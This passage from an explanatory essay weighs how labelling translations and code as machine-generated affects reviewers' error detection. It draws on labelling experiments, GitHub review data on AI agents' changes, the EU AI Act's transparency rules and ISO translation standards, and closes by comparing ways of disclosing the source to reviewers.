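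Deference would explain those missing changes. But the same translators did better work on human translation when they thought it came from a machine, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if they were deferring to it. The programmers in Khojah and colleagues' study didn't defer on average either.

The label may change which errors people look for. That would fit what 12 of Khojah and colleagues' 32 participants said, and the shift in Bertram and colleagues' experiment from looking at code to looking at tests. It could also explain the null result in Singh and colleagues' experiment, if the label led people to catch more faults of some kinds and fewer of others. But this explanation is compatible with almost any total number of errors caught, so testing it requires a count of errors by kind, which none of these experiments provides.

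The name of the job could explain why Daems and Macken's translators changed machine translation less when post-editing. But the trainees studied by Scansani and colleagues showed no reliable difference in how much they edited when they believed they were post-editing, which suggests that the name doesn't have a strong effect on its own. It also can't explain any of the results from software, because programmers have the same job whether the code is labelled as human-written or machine-generated.

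Nahar and colleagues' readers were worse at telling flawed arguments from sound ones when the arguments were labelled as human-written, which a change of threshold alone can't explain. They may have given people the benefit of the doubt and checked the reasoning less. Something similar may happen in code review, since some of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they reviewed code from familiar or more senior colleagues less thoroughly. Part of what looks like suspicion of machines could therefore be trust in people.

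The most plausible explanation is that a machine label makes some reviewers expect more errors, and that other influences offset or reverse this. The evidence that the label raises expected errors comes mostly from radiology and laboratory search. In translation, the job's name and pay are likely reasons for the difference, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

### Why the setting could matter

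The experiments also differed in who took part, what they checked and what the label said. The table compares five of them.

| Experiment | Experience with AI | Work | Form of the label | Machine's stated role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scansani and colleagues | Trained in post-editing, almost no professional practice | 60 sentences with mild faults | Description of the task | Translated everything |
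| Tang and colleagues | 20 of 28 had never used the tool | Three small programs | Told before starting | Wrote all of one program and parts of the other two |
| Khojah and colleagues | Varying trust in AI | Files of about 77 lines | Highlighted comment with the prompt | Wrote certain sections |
| Butler and colleagues | 97.8% used AI to write code | Four code changes | One sentence in the description | Assisted a named author |
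| Huang and colleagues | Before current coding tools | Patches of under three lines on average | Picture shown for five seconds | Wrote the whole patch |

What reviewers infer from the label probably depends on their experience with AI. An engineer who uses AI every day and finds its code about as reliable as a colleague's will expect the same error rate under either label, so expectations about errors should not make them review the two differently. A heavy user who has seen many strange faults may react more strongly to the label than a novice. As models improve, some reviewers may come to expect fewer errors from machines than from people. They would then need stronger evidence before flagging an error in work labelled as machine-generated, and would catch fewer errors than if it were labelled as human.

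Expectations can matter more when the work is complex, because the evidence is less clear. In the calculation above, raising the expected error rate from 5% to 20% raises the hit rate by 32 percentage points when sensitivity is 1.5. When errors are so obvious that sensitivity is 4, the same change raises the hit rate only from about 90% to 95%. This is consistent with the longer viewing times for complex code in Khojah and colleagues' experiment. Singh and colleagues' experiment was too small to test the idea properly.

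A more noticeable label should have a larger effect, and a sentence in a description is easier to miss than a picture. But people aren't good judges of what they have noticed. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Ford and colleagues in which every participant looked at the avatar images on pull requests, but only 2% reported doing so. Comparing the highlighted label with the single sentence doesn't show whether the more noticeable label had a larger effect, because one team measured gaze and the other counted comments.

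The effect of a label is harder to predict when it also names a person. A named author is accountable for the code, which may reassure reviewers that somebody has checked it. But Butler and colleagues report that Schilke and Reimann expect less trust in a person who discloses using AI than in an AI system that does the same task alone, because shared authorship makes it unclear who was in control. Butler and colleagues found no sign of this loss of trust, but their study had no condition in which the AI worked alone. The studies in the table differ in all of these ways at once, so their differing results can't be attributed to any one of them.

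### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would start with short translations or code functions, half written by people and half by a machine. Experts would correct every error they could find, then make a second version of each piece with one error added. In both the human and the machine work, half of the added errors would be typical of people and half typical of machines. Otherwise, reviewers might seem better at checking machine work only because its errors were easier to see.

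Each piece would be labelled as human work for some reviewers and machine work for others, regardless of its true source. The researchers would keep the job name, pay and instructions the same for everyone. They would record time, hits and false alarms, and calculate sensitivity and threshold under each label. An eye tracker could show whether reviewers who missed a seeded error had looked at it. If the machine label helped by making people read more of the work, a smaller share of the misses under that label would be on lines they hadn't looked at.

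Half of the reviewers would first complete a practice round with feedback, in which work under both labels was faulty equally often, to test whether expected errors matter. Telling them the error rate might not be enough, given how Tai and colleagues' students behaved. If the label works by changing how many errors reviewers expect, this practice should remove most of its effect. The results from the other half would show whether reviewers without the practice were suspicious of the machine or deferred to it.

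The researchers would also tell half of the reviewers in each group that their decision was final, and the other half that a named colleague had already checked the work and would answer for any errors. If the label works by changing who feels responsible, its effect should shrink once reviewers know who is responsible. If it changes which errors they look for, reviewers who see the machine label should find more of the errors typical of machines and fewer of those typical of people, whatever they have learned about error rates or responsibility.

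Testing whether practice removes the label's effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the effect. The earlier example needed about 160 reviewers, each checking 20 faulty and 20 sound pieces, to detect a 5-point change in hits, so this study would need about 640. Reviewers would also learn to expect frequent errors if half of the pieces were faulty. If only 20% were faulty, each person would see just eight faulty pieces, and the study would need roughly 1,600 people unless each of them checked more work.

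## Should reviewers be told that a machine did the work?

Organisations have good reason to tell reviewers when a machine did the work, mainly to clarify responsibility. Reviewers who don't know where a draft came from can't tell how many people have already thought about it or who could explain an odd passage. It's less certain that knowing the source helps them find more errors, and some ways of telling them may do harm.

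### What happens on GitHub

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where AI agents submit changes under their own accounts. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared how people reviewed changes from agents and from other people in 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. Human reviewers started 116,874 conversations about blocks of code submitted by people and 6,519 about blocks submitted by agents. Conversations about people's code averaged 1.76 comments. Those about agents' code were 11.8% longer, or about one extra comment in every five conversations.

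The extra comments may not have come from the reviewers, because the count includes the agents' own replies. When reviewers suggested an improvement, the conversation went beyond the first comment 75% of the time for agents' code but only 39% of the time for people's. The conversations that continued had about 2.2 comments in total for agents' code and 2.5 for people's, calculated from the published averages. Agents may just reply more often than people do. Reviewers' first comments were about equally long for both, relative to the amount of code.

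An agent's account name serves as a machine label, and such names appear on all of the agents' code and none of the people's. These records therefore can't show whether reviewers were reacting to the name, the code or the way agents answer questions. Zhong and colleagues also counted code as human-written if a programmer generated it with AI and submitted it personally, so the comparison group isn't purely human.

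Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed another collection of GitHub projects and found less discussion of agents' changes than of people's. Both findings could be right, because Zhong and colleagues' data leave out changes that nobody comments on. Suppose reviewers comment on 60 of every 100 changes by people and 40 of every 100 by agents, with one conversation each. At the average lengths above, there would be about 106 comments on people's changes and 79 on agents' changes, even though conversations about agents' changes are longer on average.

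Agarwal and colleagues also found that 40.1% of agents' changes had been examined only by the developer who had asked the agent to make them. The comparable figure for people's changes was 21.5%. But if that developer counts as a reviewer and not as the author, agents' changes appear to get more independent review than people's. Researchers could reasonably define the developer's role either way.

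### What practitioners say

Because the GitHub data were ambiguous, Agarwal and colleagues turned to what practitioners write about code review. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and used a language model to pick out the claims in a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026.

Some writers think review has become the bottleneck because agents produce code faster than people can check it. Others think AI can do the checking and human review is no longer necessary. Open-source maintainers complain that they receive too many poor contributions, and some writers worry that developers will stop understanding their own programs if they no longer review them carefully.

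From these claims, the researchers built a causal model with 67 links between factors such as review load, code quality and reviewers' skill. Its central idea is that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises reviews. If that's right, the effect of a label should also depend on what a team does with it.

The model is best read as a list of ideas to test. Agarwal and colleagues had one AI coder search the 3,100 documents for ways in which agents harm review and another for ways in which they help, so the number of claims on each side is a poor guide to how common each view is. They also warn that public writing over-represents early adopters and companies with a product to sell, and that AI may have written some of it.

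### Reasons to tell reviewers

People often fail to recognise machine work unless they are told, as happened with most of the uninformed programmers in Tang and colleagues' study. An organisation that says nothing therefore leaves some of its reviewers with wrong beliefs about whether a machine did the work. This matters only if those beliefs affect how well people check. The best evidence that they do is that Tang and colleagues' informed group repaired more bugs, but Singh and colleagues' much larger experiment detected no effect of the label on whether people accepted wrong code.

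Knowing the source could also help reviewers decide what to look for. In Zhong and colleagues' records, 31% of reviewers' opening comments on people's code asked for an explanation, compared with 17% on agents' code. A reviewer may see little point in asking an agent for its reasons, and may instead check whether the code does what the prompt asked. (The agents' changes may also have needed less explanation.)

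Disclosure helps reviewers target their checks only if somebody keeps their knowledge of typical machine faults up to date, because those faults change with each generation of models. A translator who learned to post-edit by looking for grammar mistakes would find far fewer of them in a current model's output, and could miss a fluent sentence that mistranslates the source.

The argument from responsibility is more convincing. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change and 19.4% a human-authored one. These are self-reports, but the concern makes sense because a reviewer who can't resolve a doubt alone needs someone to ask.

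Disclosure also lets a team count how many people have checked the work. When a change reaches a senior engineer with a developer's approval already on it, the engineer may assume that two people have thought about the code, its author and its reviewer. If an agent wrote the code at the approving developer's request, only that developer has.

Translation companies have the same problem. According to ATC, a British trade association, the international standard for translation services requires a second person to revise every translation. ATC's members debate whether post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's translation, counts as that revision or as a first translation that nobody has revised. A company can't apply either answer unless it knows which texts a machine translated.

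Labelling work as machine-generated doesn't make anyone responsible for it, so reviewers also need the name of a person who understands the work and will answer for it.

Daems and Macken's translators improved machine translations most when these were falsely labelled as human. If better pay and higher expectations explain that result, an agency tempted to lie about the source, rather than just not mention it, could offer both honestly instead. An agency that lied would also risk being found out, and in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trust fell most when someone else exposed the use of AI.

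### Reasons for caution

Disclosure may count against honest authors. Gai and colleagues found that an engineer who had used AI was rated less competent for the same code, although Butler and colleagues detected no such penalty at Microsoft. Where a penalty exists, some authors will hide their use of AI. Reviewers would then be worse off than if nobody disclosed, because they would assume that unlabelled changes were human work.

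The software could add the label automatically, as some coding agents already do, so that authors don't have to decide whether to disclose that they used a tool. Managers could also keep the labels out of performance reviews. However, an automatic label doesn't show how carefully someone checked the result.

A label can also lead to lighter checking if it comes with a less demanding job. Daems and Macken's translators changed machine translation less when the request called the work post-editing. An agency can avoid this by saying that a machine produced the draft but still asking for a text fit for publication, with the rate and time it would allow for a thorough revision. The trainees at Bologna had the same instructions under both labels and edited about equally. This is encouraging, but the study was too small to show that shared instructions solve the problem.

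Labels may have less effect as machine work becomes normal, partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose that 20% of machine-made changes and 5% of human ones contain a fault.

| Share of changes made by machines | Expected fault rate, source unknown | With a machine label | With a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 19.25% | 20% | 5% |

The machine label should raise a reviewer's expectations noticeably when machines make half of the changes, but by less than one percentage point when they make 95%. In the second case, a human label would be far more informative, so a team could label the human-made changes instead. But people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were worse at judging flawed arguments when they thought a person had written them, so a human label might make reviewers too lenient.

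Habit could weaken labels further. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes over time and commented on fewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, however, the share of merged agent changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human changes, about 14%, by early 2026. Both trends could occur together if individual reviewers relax with experience while more projects require a review. Reviewers who relax may still notice the label but have learned that the agent's code is usually good.

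Even a label that helps reviewers catch more errors can increase false alarms. In the earlier example of a reviewer checking 100 passages, the machine label led to four more hits and ten more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only five passages were faulty instead of 20, the label would lead the same reviewer to catch one more error and raise about 12 more false alarms. In that case, the label is worthwhile for a drug leaflet, where a missed error could be very harmful, but probably not for an internal newsletter.

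### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required organisations and professionals to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they don't have to label text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

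The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require that review to be done by someone with relevant knowledge, who must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Correcting spelling and grammar isn't enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. If AI substantially changes the text after the review, the exception no longer applies. The Commission's examples of exempt text include an AI-supported translation of a human-written article, provided a person has reviewed the translation. This implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest may need a label.

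The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July, the European Commission (2026) approved the text as a draft, to apply once the translations were ready and the Commission had formally adopted the guidelines. Its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted.

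This labelling duty protects readers and gives reviewers no right to know. Text that circulates only inside an organisation doesn't count as published, so a company can send its reviewer an unlabelled machine draft without breaking the rule. But the company's exemption depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer who believes a competent colleague wrote the draft may polish the style without checking the facts, which would fall short of the Commission's standard. A company that relies on the exemption therefore has a practical reason to tell its reviewers, even though the Act doesn't require it.

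Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video, so that software can detect where the content came from. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A reviewer could in principle use these marks to find out whether a machine had produced a draft, but they will seldom help the reviewers discussed here. The Commission excludes source code and the comments in it. It also lists AI translations among the minor alterations that need no mark, reasoning that they don't substantially change the meaning of the original.

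In a 2024 position paper, *Should Machine Translation be Labelled as AI-Generated Content?*, Michel Simard argues that machine-translated text is AI-generated content and should be marked as such wherever it is used. The paper responds to a Canadian government guide that asks federal institutions to tell readers when generative AI has produced a message. Simard also considers when the label can be removed or left out. Under Simard's approach, a reviser would normally receive a machine draft with its label still attached.

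Simard's position suits reviewers better. The Commission's exemption assumes that a translation keeps the meaning of the original, but reviewers have to check whether it does. Under the guidelines, a translation that drops a "not" needs no machine-readable mark, although a summary does. The Commission's approach is easier to defend as a rule about deceiving the public, one of the main risks the marking duty is meant to reduce.

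### Standards and project rules

To apply the international translation standards, a company has to know whether a machine produced the draft. ISO 17100 sets requirements for translation services but excludes raw machine translation followed by post-editing (ISO, 2015). That process has a separate standard, ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017). Both standards are current, but ISO has marked them for revision. They apply to companies that choose to follow them or whose clients ask for them.

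ISO (2017) defines post-editing as work on machine translation, but its definition of revision doesn't specify who or what produced the translation. A company that openly follows ISO 18587 can hardly hide the source from its post-editors. It could still have a second person revise the post-edited text without telling them that a machine first translated it.

That second step may become more common. DIN's (2026) contents list for the draft of the new ISO 18587 has a section on post-editing followed by one on revision, and an annex on generative AI and large language models. Jane Crossley, writing for ATC about ISO's update, says the new version will follow the structure of ISO 17100 because the process and quality should be similar whether a person or a machine translates first. ISO is also at an early stage of drafting a replacement for ISO 17100 itself.

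Open-source projects have gone further than the law or the standards in asking authors to tell reviewers that they used AI. Rahman and colleagues summarise research on these policies, which generally let contributors use AI if they disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. Such a policy addresses the main weakness of a label alone, because it identifies a responsible person as well as a tool.

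Rahman and colleagues also cite evidence that projects with such policies see more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review. This doesn't show that the policies caused either change. A project may adopt a policy because poor AI contributions are already taking up its reviewers' time, and those contributions could also lead to longer discussions. More discussion also doesn't mean that reviewers catch more faults.

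### Ways of telling reviewers

An organisation that decides to disclose still has to choose what to tell reviewers and when. The table compares five designs with the closest experiments.

| Design | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | Tang, Singh, Butler and their colleagues | More bugs repaired in one small study; no detectable effect on decisions or number of comments in two larger ones |
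| Label with the prompt and known faults | Khojah and colleagues, with a prompt but no list of faults | Longer looking; errors not counted |
| First reading without the label | Iannone and colleagues, who revealed supposed sources after a first choice | Some participants appeared to switch to the "human" patch |
| Equal checks for all work | No direct test | Unknown |
| Label showing who has checked the work | No direct test | Unknown |

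A bare label takes the least effort to add, but it is also the design reviewers are most likely to miss. The Commission's guidelines for public labels rule out any notice that people can easily overlook, and the same standard would be sensible for labels aimed at reviewers. A sentence at the end of a long description would probably not meet that standard.

Showing reviewers the prompt gives them something to check the work against, and some of Khojah and colleagues' participants used it that way. For a translation, the equivalent would be the instructions and word list given to the system. A list of the model's known faults, such as leaving out clauses from long sentences, could also help, but reviewers might concentrate on those faults and miss others. A fair test would include both listed and unlisted faults. It would also give some reviewers of human work a similar list, since any checklist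 might help, whoever or whatever did the work.

With a delayed label, reviewers read the work once and record the problems they find. They then learn who or what produced it and read it again. The label can't affect their first judgement, though they may guess the source, and on the second reading they can look for a machine's typical faults. The drawback is that a second reading takes time. Reviewers would also find some extra errors on a second reading even if the label had no effect, so researchers would need a comparison group that read the work twice without learning its source.

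Another risk is that the label itself could sway reviewers. Some participants in Iannone and colleagues' study seem to have changed their choice after seeing the labels, although both patches fixed the flaw. A team could guard against this by asking reviewers who change a decision after learning the source to point to a specific fault.

A team can set checks by how complex the work is and how much harm an error could do, and apply the same rules to work from people and machines. It then doesn't have to decide which source deserves more suspicion. Singh and colleagues found that complexity made people accept more wrong suggestions, which gives some support to this approach. Equal checks would also protect against trusting people too much, as when Microsoft's engineers gave higher ratings to code supposedly written by a Principal Engineer.

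Rahman and colleagues describe a related design by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, who worked with 17 practitioners on a review process for generated code, with several layers of checking depending on risk. In a follow-up survey, 43 people evaluated the process, but their opinions don't show how many errors it catches. A team could set the same minimum checks for all work and still disclose the source, so reviewers can add checks where they see a reason to.

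The last design labels work by who has checked it rather than who produced it. *Labels on Translation Output* (2024) proposes two labels for translations. BRT marks a translation that a qualified professional has checked properly. UMT covers everything else, including raw machine translation, machine translation checked without reference to the original, and human translation with no qualified professional involved.

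These labels are meant mainly to help readers judge the risk of an error, but the idea would also suit reviewers. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review software separate an agent's claims from evidence that a person has confirmed. A reviewer could then see, for example, that an agent reports passing all the tests, that a named developer has run them again, and that nobody has yet checked what happens when the input is empty. Unlike a label that only identifies the work as machine or human, this would show where more checking is needed. But reviewers might skip whatever a colleague has marked as checked, so the idea needs a trial with deliberately planted errors in both the checked and the unchecked parts.
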